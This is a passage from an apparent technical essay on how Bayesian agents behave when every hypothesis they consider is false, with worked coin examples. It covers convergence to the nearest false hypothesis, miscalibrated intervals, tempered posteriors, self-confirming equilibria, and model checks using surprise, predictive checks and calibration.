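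The method was tested on a simulated Bayesian agent with noise added to its recorded beliefs. Excess movement was 0.0241 before correction, close to the predicted 0.025, and −0.0013 after, which is not significantly different from zero. The slope went from −0.0352 to 0.0021. Claude Opus 4.8 had first noticed the bias while looking for bugs, but its proposed fix did not remove all of it.

The correction assumes that errors are independent from one round to the next, which would be false if a judge repeatedly misread the same model in the same way. The correction can also remove some real movement, because a model that tends to overreact and then reverse itself produces successive changes with a negative product even without noise, and the method then subtracts too much. Subtracting too much would hide overreaction, so it can't explain why Akke and colleagues found so much of it.

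Augenblick and Rabin already knew that noise adds $2\sigma^2$ to movement, but they used the result only to judge whether noise could explain their findings. In one simulation, they added enough noise that, when the true belief was 50%, the recorded beliefs fell within a range 20 percentage points wide 95% of the time. This made movement only about 8% too high. To explain the 20% excess among the geopolitical forecasters, the range would have to be nearly 50 points wide, which they consider implausible.

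He and colleagues do not discuss the bias, but independent noise would have lowered their scores, so it cannot explain the positive ones. A judge whose errors depend on the stage of the argument could produce positive scores. If GPT-4o gives cautious readings of a model's opening lines and more extreme readings of its conclusions, the slope will be positive even if the model's belief never changes.

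The two studies also used different tasks. He and colleagues measured how beliefs changed while a model reasoned without outside evidence, whereas Akke and colleagues supplied new results in every round. A model could hold on to its opinion while reasoning and still give too much weight to new data. Neither study recorded what the models expected to believe next, so a Bayesian agent with a mistaken view of its evidence could have produced either result.

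## What the record shows when every hypothesis is false

A Bayesian agent with a mistaken model of its evidence still follows Bayes' rule at every step, so its log may contain nothing that looks like an error. Its eventual beliefs depend on whether its hypothesis space contains the truth.

### When one hypothesis is true

If the hypothesis space does contain the truth, the agent has a strong guarantee, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* It applies when the set of hypotheses is finite or countable, no two hypotheses give the same probabilities, and the observations are independent draws from the distribution that one of them describes. If the prior gives that hypothesis any positive probability, its posterior probability converges to 1 with probability one, and after some finite number of observations it remains the most probable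 hypothesis forever.

The proof can be understood by counting evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. On average, each observation moves the odds of the true hypothesis against a false hypothesis $h$ by the KL divergence of $h$ from the truth:

$$D(p \,\|\, h) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{P(x \mid h)}$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of the observations. The divergence is zero if $h$ gives the same probabilities as $p$, and positive otherwise. If the coin agent's coin has a 0.8 chance of heads, the true hypothesis gains an average of 0.28 bits per flip over the fair-coin hypothesis and 1.2 bits per flip over the 0.2 hypothesis. Unlucky flips can reverse these gains for a while, but not in the long run.

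The guarantee is weaker when observations depend on one another, partly because two hypotheses may stop making different predictions. Bengio and colleagues show that the true hypothesis's posterior is still unlikely to fall far below its prior. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the posterior has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of never falling below $\delta$ times the prior. If the prior is one third, for example, the posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below about 0.017.

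### The nearest false hypothesis

Suppose instead that the coin's chance of heads is 0.6. The agent's three hypotheses are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so all of them are false and the model is misspecified. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that in such cases, when the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. According to Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, Berk's conditions were rather restrictive, but later work reached similar results in far more general settings.

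To see why, take the average change in the log-odds of one false hypothesis against another:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x \mid h_1)}{P(x \mid h_2)} = D(p \,\|\, h_2) - D(p \,\|\, h_1)$$

The terms that involve only $p$ cancel, so the odds drift towards whichever hypothesis has the smaller divergence. For the coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, the divergences for the hypotheses 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are 0.551, 0.029 and 0.151 bits. The fair-coin hypothesis therefore gains about 0.12 bits per flip on its closest rival. After 1,000 flips with 600 heads, it leads by 122 bits, and a log with three decimal places shows 0.000, 1.000 and 0.000. A fair coin would lead to the same row. The agent keeps forecasting heads with probability 0.5, and further flips make it more certain that the coin is fair.

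The nearest hypothesis in this sense may not be the numerically closest. If the coin's chance of heads is 0.655, then 0.8 is closer than 0.5, but the posterior still concentrates on 0.5. This is because the 0.8 hypothesis gives tails a probability of only 0.2, and KL divergence heavily penalises assigning low probabilities to outcomes that happen. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that this makes conclusions sensitive to outliers. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so removing one extreme observation, or slightly changing how the model treats rare events, can change the answer substantially.

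Shalizi extends Berk's result to observations that depend on one another in complicated ways. Under suitable conditions on the prior and the process that produces the data, a hypothesis's probability shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to its divergence per observation minus the lowest available. The conditions must relate the prior to the process, since Shalizi's methods give no guarantee from conditions on the prior alone.

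### Intervals of the wrong width

Many models have a continuous range of hypotheses, such as every possible weight of an object. Statisticians often summarise the posterior with a 95% credible interval, a range that contains 95% of its probability. With a correct model and plenty of data, the posterior is close to a bell curve. Under the same conditions, if many people repeated the experiment, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value.

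Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) found that the bell curve survives misspecification. As Jewson explains, it now gathers around the parameter value with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, but its width no longer matches the variation between repeated experiments. For one parameter and $n$ independent observations, the two variances are approximately

$$\text{posterior variance} \approx \frac{1}{nH}, \qquad \text{variance of the estimate across experiments} \approx \frac{V}{nH^2}.$$

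$H$ measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, averaged over observations, and $V$ measures how much its slope there varies between observations. If the model is correct, $V$ equals $H$, so the two variances agree.

Suppose someone weighs an object 100 times and assumes that the scale's errors have a standard deviation of 1 gram, when it is really 2 grams. With a flat prior, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1 grams, and the 95% interval extends 0.196 grams on either side of the average reading. But averages of 100 readings from this scale have a standard deviation of 0.2 grams, so only about 67% of such intervals contain the true weight. If the scale were more precise than assumed, the intervals would be too wide.

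Taking 10,000 readings instead of 100 makes the interval ten times narrower, but it also makes the average ten times more precise, and the coverage stays at 67%. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (Miller, 2019) gives general conditions under which a posterior concentrates and becomes bell-shaped, whether or not any model is correct. A logged bell curve that keeps narrowing is therefore weak evidence that the agent's intervals have their stated coverage.

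### Two equally wrong hypotheses

Now suppose the coin is fair and the agent considers only 0.2 and 0.8, starting from even odds. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use this example. By symmetry, the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.8 by four, which is two bits, and each tail takes two bits away:

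$$\log_2 \frac{P(0.8 \mid \text{data})}{P(0.2 \mid \text{data})} = 2\,(\text{heads} - \text{tails})$$

The log-odds are a random walk, so the agent's belief tends to move away from 50% even though the evidence favours neither hypothesis on average. An agent that has seen 52 heads and 48 tails has log-odds of 8 bits, or 256:1, and gives the 0.8 hypothesis a probability of 99.6%. A surplus of four heads or four tails is enough to push one of the hypotheses above 99%. After 100 flips, about 76% of agents will be at least this confident in one of the two equally wrong hypotheses. After 10,000 flips, about 98% will be.

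The 52 heads are strong evidence for 0.8 over 0.2. But a fair coin would make those flips about 300 million times as probable as 0.8 does. The log doesn't include this comparison because the agent never considered a fair coin.

The biologist Ziheng Yang described a milder puzzle called the fair-balance paradox. Suppose a balance has no bias, and an agent with a symmetrical prior over all possible biases asks whether it tilts left or right. After many measurements, the probability the agent assigns to a rightward tilt is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It doesn't approach 50% as measurements accumulate because it depends on how many standard errors the average measurement is from zero, which varies just as much in large samples as in small ones.

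Yang's agent is in a better position than the two-hypothesis coin agent because its space includes biases arbitrarily close to zero. In a coin version of Yang's problem, the agent would spread its prior evenly over all chances of heads from 0 to 1. After 52 heads in 100 flips, it would be about 65% confident that the coin favours heads. Its forecast of heads on the next flip would be close to 0.52, whereas the two-hypothesis agent's is nearly 0.8. It might be misled about the direction of the bias, but it would know that the bias was small.

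Exact ties are rare, but misspecification also slows learning when one hypothesis is better. If the coin's chance of heads is 0.6, the agent will eventually settle on 0.8, but after 50 flips about 6% of agents will still favour 0.2. If the chance were 0.8, fewer than one in a million would. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that each bad hypothesis is more likely to fit the data well by luck under misspecification, so in a hypothesis space with enormous numbers of them, some probably will.

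### When the posterior misses the best hypothesis

In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford prove that the posterior may never concentrate on the best available hypothesis, even with unlimited data. Their agent learns to sort items into two classes. Each hypothesis combines a classifier, which guesses an item's class from one of the item's features, with a fixed probability that the guess is wrong.

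Suppose one good classifier is wrong on 20% of items and infinitely many bad ones are each wrong on 35%. The bad classifiers are always right on the easy 30% of items. On the other 70%, each is right half the time, independently of the others.

In a sample of 10,000 items, about 7,000 are hard. Any particular bad classifier has a probability of only $2^{-7000}$ of getting all of them right, but one of the first $2^{7000}$ or so on the list probably will. Grünwald and Langford use priors that decline slowly along the list, so a classifier at that position has a prior penalty of roughly 7,000 bits. The good classifier is near the top but makes about 2,000 errors, which lower its log likelihood by about 7,219 bits. The lucky classifier has made no errors, so its log posterior is about 200 bits higher than the good one's. On new items it is wrong 35% of the time, like all the other bad ones.

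The lucky classifier loses probability as it makes mistakes, but by then another classifier on the list has a perfect record. The most probable classifier keeps changing, and it is never the good one. When the best classifier has an error rate of 20%, the most probable one can have an error rate that stays at any level up to about 36%. A small change to the construction extends the result to an agent that averages its forecasts over the whole posterior.

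The good classifier's hypothesis is false because it treats the other features as irrelevant, although each of them reveals the class on an easy item. If the hypothesis were true, the guarantee for true hypotheses would apply and the posterior would converge on it. Theorems like Berk's usually assume that the hypothesis space either is fairly simple or includes every mixture of its members, and this space meets neither condition. Bengio and colleagues say that their convergence result can be adapted to a misspecified model by replacing the true theory with the theories nearest to it. This adaptation works for a finite set of theories, but Grünwald and Langford's example shows that it can fail for an infinite one.

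People use Bayes' rule with false models all the time, often because they do not know how the errors in their data arise. Grünwald and Langford give this answer to Bayesians who might object that the rule was not designed for false models. They also show that the data contain enough information to reach the best error rate, since a simple method converges on it by adding a penalty for low prior probability to each classifier's observed error rate. They concede that their way of turning classifiers into probabilities is more common for classifiers with numerical outputs than for yes-or-no classifiers.

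Grünwald and van Ommen found similar trouble in linear regression, one of the most widely used statistical methods. In their main experiment, the agent predicts a number from up to 50 input variables and has to learn how many of them matter. Only four do, each with a coefficient of 0.1. The agent assumes that the random noise has the same variance everywhere. This assumption is false in one version of the experiment, where a coin toss decides whether each data point is ordinary or has all its inputs and its output equal to zero. The ordinary points in that version are noisier than those in the version with a correct model, so that the average noise is the same in both.

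When the noise was constant, the agent performed excellently. With half the points at zero, it gave most of its probability to models with too many variables and was overconfident about its predictions, even though those points lie exactly on the correct line and the space contains a hypothesis with the right coefficients and the right average noise. Up to about 100 data points, its squared prediction error was about three times that of the best hypothesis. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer with 100 possible variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect it would never recover with infinitely many variables, though their experiments can't prove this. Several standard non-Bayesian methods, including forms of cross-validation, also had serious problems with these data.

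The agent's predictive distribution still gave high probability to what happened, sometimes higher than the best single hypothesis did. A mixture can do this even when every hypothesis in it is wrong. Before the first flip of the tied coin, an even mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 gives heads its true probability, 0.5. In the regression, uncertainty about many coefficients makes the combined forecast vague where the inputs are large and precise where they are all zero. The real noise follows a similar pattern, which no single hypothesis in the space can describe. The bad hypotheses keep their probability because together they forecast the noise well, so the log would mislead someone who used it to find out which variables matter.

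### Tempering the update

It may seem odd to assign probabilities to hypotheses when all of them are false. Jewson describes an alternative interpretation, due mainly to Bissiri and colleagues, in which the posterior is a compromise. Among all distributions $q$ over the hypotheses, it is the one that minimises

$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[-\log P(x \mid h)\right] + D(q \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

with $w = 1$. The first term penalises a poor fit to the data and the second penalises moving away from the prior. Nothing in this requires a true hypothesis, and nothing in it requires $w$ to be 1. With another value, the solution is a tempered posterior:

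$$P_w(h \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid h)^w\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(x \mid h')^w\,P(h')}$$

The learning rate $w$ multiplies every weight of evidence, so the earlier agent that squared its likelihood ratios had a learning rate of 2. Statisticians who worry about false models usually choose a rate below 1.

With a rate of ¼, each flip moves the agent in the tied example by half a bit instead of two. After 52 heads and 48 tails, it gives the 0.8 hypothesis a probability of 80% instead of 99.6%, and after 100 flips only about 19% of agents are more than 99% confident in either hypothesis. But a fixed rate only delays the problem, since about 90% of these agents are that confident after 10,000 flips. If the coin's chance of heads is 0.8, the lower rate only slows the agent down. With average evidence, it needs about 22 flips to reach 99% instead of six.

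Grünwald and van Ommen choose the rate from the data with a method called SafeBayes. One version goes through the observations in order for each candidate rate. At each observation, it scores the hypotheses separately and averages their penalties, using the posterior weights from before that observation. It then chooses the rate with the lowest total penalty. Because it never scores the combined forecast, bad hypotheses that form a good mixture still receive high penalties. In the regression experiments, SafeBayes did slightly worse than the standard method when the model was correct and far better when it was false. With half the points at zero, it needed about twice as much data to reach a given accuracy, reasonably, since those points carry little information.

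Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, set aside part of the data to judge the learning rate. They explain that the more obvious approach, giving the rate a prior and learning it along with the other unknowns, isn't justified. The best rate depends on the purpose, since one that makes good forecasts may differ from one that gives the nearest parameter value enough probability. Jewson adds that one rate cannot in general correct the widths of the intervals for all parameters at once.

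Tempering also makes the log harder to read. The ratio of new to old odds is the likelihood ratio raised to the power $w$, so an observer needs to know $w$ to recover the likelihood ratio. If the agent revises $w$ while learning, each change reweights all the past data, so a row may differ from the one before it even if the latest observation favoured no hypothesis.

### Actions that produce their own evidence

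So far the agent's beliefs have had no effect on what it observes. When an agent acts, its beliefs influence its actions, which influence the data it learns from. The false hypothesis nearest to the truth can then depend on what the agent does.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such an agent can settle. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best response to correct beliefs about what the others do. Berk-Nash equilibrium relaxes the requirement that beliefs be correct. For a single agent, let $\sigma(a)$ be the probability that its strategy chooses action $a$, let $Q_a$ be the true distribution of results after that action, and let $Q_{h,a}$ be the distribution that hypothesis $h$ predicts. The divergence of $h$ under the strategy is

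$$K(\sigma, h) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,D(Q_a \,\|\, Q_{h,a}).$$

A strategy is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is optimal for some belief that gives positive probability only to hypotheses with the lowest $K$. An action the agent never takes has zero weight in $K$, so the results it would have had do not affect the agent's beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a Bayesian agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

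One of their examples formalises a story from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, and then watches a second one. In truth, both performances are random draws from the same bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and nothing the instructor says makes any difference. Students who do badly the first time will usually do better the second time, and those who do well will usually do worse. This is regression to the mean, and the instructor's model leaves it out. She believes that

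$$\text{second performance} = \text{first performance} + \text{effect of her response} + \text{noise}.$$

Suppose a teacher starts by criticising performances below average and praising the rest. Students improve by an average of 0.80 after criticism and get worse by an average of 0.80 after praise. The hypothesis that best fits her data gives criticism an effect of +0.80 and praise an effect of −0.80, although both effects are really zero.

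She now has a reason to criticise more, but criticising a good performance is dishonest and damages her reputation, and the harm is proportional to how far the performance is above average. If the harm is 1.81 per standard deviation, criticism seems worthwhile to her for any performance less than 0.88 standard deviations above average. Data gathered under that rule would further increase the apparent difference between criticism and praise, and raise the cut-off to about 0.97. The cut-off eventually settles at 1. She then criticises 84% of performances, including many good ones, and believes that criticism adds 0.29 and praise subtracts 1.53. Both figures match what she sees, because she praises only outstanding performances and a large drop nearly always follows them.

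The instructor tries both responses regularly and sees every result, so a lack of experiments does not explain her mistake. Her log would show her beliefs converging steadily on two precise numbers, and a new instructor who followed the same policy would collect data that seemed to confirm them. She could correct the mistake by adding one parameter to her model, an unknown coefficient that multiplies the first performance. She would then learn that the coefficient and both effects are zero.

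In other cases, each pure strategy leads to beliefs that favor switching away from it. Esponda and Pouzo consider a monopolist that can charge 2 or 10 and sells 34 units at the lower price and 2 at the higher one, for revenues of 68 and 20. But the monopolist's model allows only demand curves that are too flat. If it always charges 2, the best-fitting curve predicts 10 sales at the higher price, for a revenue of 100, so it wants to switch. If it always charges 10, every curve that fits makes 2 look better. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which it charges 2 in 35 out of 36 periods and believes that both prices earn about 67.

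### A world that contains the agent

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to infra-Bayesianism, argues that no real agent can avoid these problems by making its hypothesis space big enough to include the truth. To use a hypothesis, an agent has to calculate the probabilities that the hypothesis assigns to observations, so the hypothesis can't require more computation than the agent is capable of. But the agent is part of the world, so a complete hypothesis about the world would have to cover all of the agent's own computation as well as everything else that happens, which would make it too complex for the agent to use. Two agents that try to predict each other face the same problem, because if both models were perfect, each agent's model of the other would contain a perfect model of itself.

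The introduction illustrates the danger with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A predictor called Omega will ask an agent called Bob one of them. Bob may decline to bet, or bet on the answer and win $1.10 if he is right or lose $1 if he is wrong. He assumes the bet is fair, so he expects to gain 5 cents on average. But Omega can foresee Bob's answer to each question and asks one he will get wrong, if there is one. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he actually loses 47.5 cents on average (0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1).

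Infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of a research programme led by Vanessa Kosoy, allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions. Such a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Another agent, Ingrid, believes that each answer is equally likely to be yes or no but makes no assumption about how Omega chooses the question. She judges each action by its worst expected result over the distributions in the set. For any bet she might make, some way of choosing the question leads to an expected loss, so she declines and gets zero.

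Ingrid's caution has a drawback, since she would also decline a good bet if Omega chose by tossing a coin. Bob could also avoid the problem by including the hypothesis that the question depends on how he would answer. The introduction regards this as an odd view of cause and effect, but it describes his situation. Ingrid's beliefs are harder for an observer to record, because a log with one probability per hypothesis can't represent a set of distributions.

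The main reply to the argument is that an agent may not need an exact hypothesis. One commenter on the introduction doubts that learning requires simulating the whole process. In the commenter's example, a hidden rule assigns a number to any network of points and links, either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other or the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are very hard to calculate for large networks, but a learner can tell the two rules apart by asking about a network in which every point is linked to every other. A respondent accepts this but calls such cases contrived, and considers it extremely implausible that a learnable hypothesis space would contain an exact description of the universe.

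Shalizi gives an example in which every hypothesis is false and none is closest to the truth. A process produces zeros and ones, and the ones always come in unbroken runs of even length. Each of the agent's hypotheses predicts the next symbol from some fixed number of earlier symbols. None is exactly right, because a run of ones can be longer than any fixed window, and the agent then can't tell whether the run is at an odd or even position. This happens less often with a longer window, so the hypotheses can approximate the process as closely as one likes. With a suitable prior, probability moves towards longer and longer windows, so the log never settles on one hypothesis even though the forecasts keep improving.

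Bengio and colleagues, who want to use Bayesian methods to block dangerous actions by AI systems, also think it is a problem to require a complete true theory. They suggest looking for guarantees that need only partial explanations of the data, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong.

How well an approximation works depends on the hypothesis space as well as on the world. The introduction to infra-Bayesianism considers an agent that believes coin flips are independent and starts by treating every possible chance of heads as equally probable. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, it forecasts heads with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$. If the results alternate between heads and tails, the forecast approaches ½, which misses the pattern but gets the overall frequency right. If they come in blocks that double in length, with one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on,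 the forecast never becomes reliable. After the first 1,023 flips, the agent gives tails a probability of about two thirds, and the next 1,024 flips are all heads. An agent that considered only hypotheses in which each flip tends to repeat the last one would do very well on the same sequence, because the result changes only nine times in the first 1,023 flips.

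## Checking a Bayesian agent's model against its data

When the coin's results came in lengthening blocks, the agent's posterior narrowed even though its forecasts kept failing. To catch a false model, an observer therefore needs to know how well the agent predicted its observations. The observer can track this by adding the marginal likelihood to each row of the log, which is the probability the agent gave to the observation just before making it.

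### Surprise

Surprise is this probability on a logarithmic scale:

$$S_t = -\log_2 P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

An outcome with a probability of ½ has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits. The coin agent had the same posterior after the coin landed heads as after it landed on its edge, but the surprise was 1 bit for heads and 11 bits for the edge.

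A high total does not by itself mean that the model is false. An agent that correctly believes a coin is fair has a surprise of 1 bit on every flip, for ever. The observer should compare the surprise with what the agent expected, which is the average over its predictive distribution just before the observation:

$$H_t = -\sum_y P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

If the agent's predictions are right, the difference between $S_t$ and $H_t$ is zero on average. To calculate $H_t$, the observer needs the agent's probability for every possible outcome, not just the one that happened.

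This comparison quickly reveals the error in the model of the agent that considers only 0.2 and 0.8 when the coin is fair. Once the agent is nearly sure of 0.8, a head has a surprise of 0.32 bits and a tail 2.32 bits. It expects an average of 0.72 bits per flip, but a fair coin gives it 1.32. The averages are the same if it is nearly sure of 0.2. After 52 heads and 48 tails, its total surprise is 129 bits. At the start it expected about 73 bits, with a standard deviation of about 8, so the total is seven standard deviations too high, which its posterior of 99.6% for 0.8 does not show.

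A model with low surprise can also be false. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiments, the combined forecasts had much lower surprise than the best single hypothesis, which they call hypercompression. If that hypothesis were true, the chance of the combined forecasts beating it by at least 20 bits would be less than one in a million.

Some researchers use a different measure, Bayesian surprise, which is the KL divergence between the agent's prior and posterior. An observer can calculate it from the belief log alone, but can't use it to distinguish the head from the edge. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) also points out that each new observation moves the posterior less as data accumulate, so the measure can miss rare but important anomalies.

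### An alternating coin

Suppose the original coin agent, with hypotheses 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, sees heads, tails, heads, tails and so on for 20 flips. After ten of each, it gives the fair-coin hypothesis a probability of 97.7%. Its total surprise is 21.6 bits. An agent that was sure from the start that the coin was fair would have had exactly 20 bits, and the other 1.6 come from starting out unsure. Over the last ten flips, the agent's surprise is 10.2 bits, and it expected 10.0.

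Any other order of ten heads and ten tails would give the same total, because none of the agent's hypotheses depends on order. But this coin alternated between heads and tails for all 20 flips, and the probability of a fair coin doing that is only 1 in 524,288.

A fair coin is equally unlikely to produce any other particular sequence of 20 flips, however jumbled. The alternating sequence is suspicious because its number of switches is extreme, and the observer has to think of counting them. The other way to expose the failure is to think of a new hypothesis, such as that the coin alternates, starting with heads. The data have a probability of 1 under this hypothesis and about one in a million under the fair-coin hypothesis. Even with a prior of 0.001, the new hypothesis would end up about 3,000 times as probable as the fair coin. If the agent had included it from the start, it would have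 become more probable than the fair coin on the ninth flip.

### Prior and posterior predictive checks

Statisticians have a general method for finding failures like this one. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, splits a model into two parts:

$$P(h, x) = P(h \mid x)\,P(x)$$

Here $x$ is the whole data set. The posterior, $P(h \mid x)$, is for estimation. The other factor, $P(x)$, is the probability the model gave to the data, and it is for criticism. To use it, a statistician carries out a prior predictive check:

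1. Choose a statistic, such as the number of switches, that would be unusual if the model were wrong in some way that matters.
2. Draw a hypothesis at random from the prior and use it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one.
3. Calculate the statistic for the simulated data, and repeat many times.
4. See where the real value falls among the simulated ones.

For the coin agent, only about one simulated sequence in 1.5 million would have 19 switches. In *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, Bailey and Box (1980) say that conclusions from the posterior are appropriate only after such a check has failed to discredit the model.

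Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, developed the other common version, the posterior predictive check. It follows the same steps, except that the hypotheses in step 2 come from the posterior. The result is often a single number,

$$p = P\big(T(x^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(x) \mid x\big),$$

where $T$ is the statistic and $x^{\text{rep}}$ is a simulated data set. For the alternating coin, $p$ is about 1 in 536,000.

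The two checks can disagree. Suppose an agent assigns a prior probability of 0.999 to a coin having a 0.2 chance of heads and 0.001 to it having a 0.8 chance, and then sees 16 heads in 20 flips. Under this prior, the chance of 16 or more heads was about 0.06%, so the model fails Box's check. The posterior puts almost all its probability on 0.8, and 63% of sequences simulated from it have at least 16 heads, so the model passes Rubin's. Blei (2011), in *Posterior Predictive Checks*, quotes Rubin's argument that a study of certain drugs may be concerned with how well the model fits those drugs, and not with new drugs from the same population. Similarly, the agent has recovered from its bad prior for this coin, but Box's check still matters if the agent will start from the same prior with every new coin.

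The term "prior predictive check" now has a second meaning. In ArviZ's *Prior and Posterior predictive checks*, it means comparing data simulated from the prior with expert knowledge of the subject, before looking at any real data. This could catch an absurd prior before the agent begins to learn.

The results of all these checks depend on which statistic is chosen. Ten heads out of 20 is the most typical result for a fair coin, so checking the number of heads would reveal nothing about the alternating coin. The textbook chapter *Posterior predictive checking* gives the opposite example, a basketball player who has a long run of successful shots followed by a long run of misses. The player's overall success rate looks ordinary, but the sequence switches between successes and misses only once.

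### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if 70% of the events it rates at 70% happen, and likewise for every other probability. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian agent must be certain that its forecasts will be well calibrated in the long run. This also applies to any subset of the forecasts chosen by a rule that uses only earlier observations.

The theorem holds for any model, so an agent with a false model is just as certain as one with a true model. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) similarly point out in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that an agent gives zero probability to the data that would prevent it from converging on the truth, even if the truth lies outside its hypothesis space. An observer must therefore compare the agent's forecasts with what happened.

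Comparing forecasts with outcomes easily exposes the error when the coin is fair and the agent has become sure that the probability of heads is 0.8, because events it rates at 80% happen half the time. The error is harder to detect with the alternating coin. The agent's forecasts for heads average about 52%, and half the flips land heads, so its calibration looks good. But on the ten flips immediately after a head, it gave heads an average probability of 55%, and none landed heads. The observer has to choose the right subset of forecasts to find the error, just as a predictive check needs the right statistic.

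Researchers can check calibration while an experiment is still running. *Active Inference with People* (2026) describes experiments in which a Bayesian model decides what to ask each participant next, so a bad model leads to bad data as well as bad conclusions. Halfway through two experiments, the researchers compared the model's predictions with people's actual responses. The match was good, but in the first experiment the observed rates were somewhat closer to 0 or 1 than predicted. This slight underconfidence suggested adding a parameter to the model. Such a comparison tests both the agent's model and any approximations in its calculations.

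### A hypothesis for everything else

An agent could try to detect its own failure by including a catch-all hypothesis, like that of the open-minded Bayesians, that all its listed hypotheses are false. To update the probability of the catch-all, the agent needs to know how probable the data would be if the catch-all were true, and that number is hard to justify.

Suppose the coin agent gives the catch-all a prior of 0.001 before the 20 alternating flips. If it assumes that an unknown process would be equally likely to produce any sequence, the catch-all has the same likelihood as the fair coin, and its posterior probability is about 0.3%. If it assumes that an unknown process would produce one of a thousand equally likely simple patterns, including this one, the catch-all's likelihood is 1/1,000, and it ends up about three times as probable as the fair coin. The flips are the same in both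 cases, and nothing in the agent's model favours either assumption.

Gelman and Shalizi do not think that adding a catch-all hypothesis solves the problem. They argue that even if the agent could calculate the likelihood of this hypothesis, including it would generally change the posterior substantially. If the catch-all then receives most of the posterior probability, the agent also can't forecast the next flip unless it has some idea of how likely each outcome is under the catch-all.

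### Is model checking Bayesian?

Box thought criticism needed a different kind of reasoning from estimation. In *Ecumenism in statistics* (Box, 1982), he says that Bayesian methods completely solve the problem of estimation and can help to compare models, but cannot deal with the most essential part of criticism. Gelman and Shalizi build a philosophy of statistics on this division. They compare the scientist to an employer, and an idealised Bayesian agent to an employee whom the employer cannot fully supervise. The agent is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true and learns only by conditionalization. The scientist knows that all the hypotheses are false, and has to check from outside whether the errors are bad enough to matter.

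One example comes from Gelman's research on how redrawing electoral districts affects American state legislatures. The usual model assumed that redrawing shifted the balance between the parties by a fixed amount. A graph of the data against the fitted model showed that this was wrong, although the researchers had no alternative in mind. They then fitted a model in which the effect depended on the previous balance, and found that redrawing mainly reduced the existing bias, whichever party it favoured. A posterior over the original model's parameters could not have revealed this dependence.

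Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that checks are important but objects to rejecting a model without an alternative. Kruschke generated 50 data points from a gentle curve, with some extreme values, and fitted a straight line. A statistic comparing the two end points with two middle points gave a $p$ of 0.116, too high to reject the line by the usual standards. But when Kruschke added a term for curvature and allowed for extreme values, the 95% posterior interval for the curvature was 0.201 to 0.258, well above zero. Kruschke then invented an arbitrary statistic to make the correct model look bad, and got a $p$ of 0.032.

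Kruschke concludes that anyone who suspects a problem should write it into a wider model and update as usual. For the alternating coin, the wider model could say that the coin switches sides with some unknown probability $s$. A fair coin is the case where $s$ is ½. If every value of $s$ is equally probable at first, the probability of the 20 flips is

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 s^{19}\,ds = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{40}.$$

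This is about 26,000 times the probability under the fair coin, so even with a prior of 0.001 the new model is favored by about 79 to 1. Nobody had to guess that the coin alternates perfectly, because the prior covers every value of $s$. Spreading the prior this way makes the data 20 times less probable than under a model that assumes perfect alternation. This penalty also protects the agent against far-fetched alternatives, and it is missing when someone chooses a statistic after seeing the data.

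Gelman and Shalizi disagree with Kruschke less in practice than it sounds, since they also prefer to expand a model until it includes the alternatives. They differ over the step before that. Kruschke saw the curve in a plot, which is how Gelman and Shalizi recommend checking models, and suggests that human vision may be a form of Bayesian inference over a vast stock of familiar patterns. That may be right, but the model did not include the patterns Kruschke drew on.

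Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, concede several gaps. Deborah Mayo had asked how they decide when a discrepancy is large enough to act on, and they admit they are still struggling with this in their applied work. Richard Morey and colleagues had objected to their treating a prior as a device for stabilising estimates instead of as a real probability distribution. If the prior does not express beliefs, it is unclear what the posterior means or what a failed prediction refutes. Gelman and Shalizi also wonder how an artificial intelligence could carry out predictive checks without a "homunculus" inside it to compare the simulated data with the real data.

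### Using the data twice

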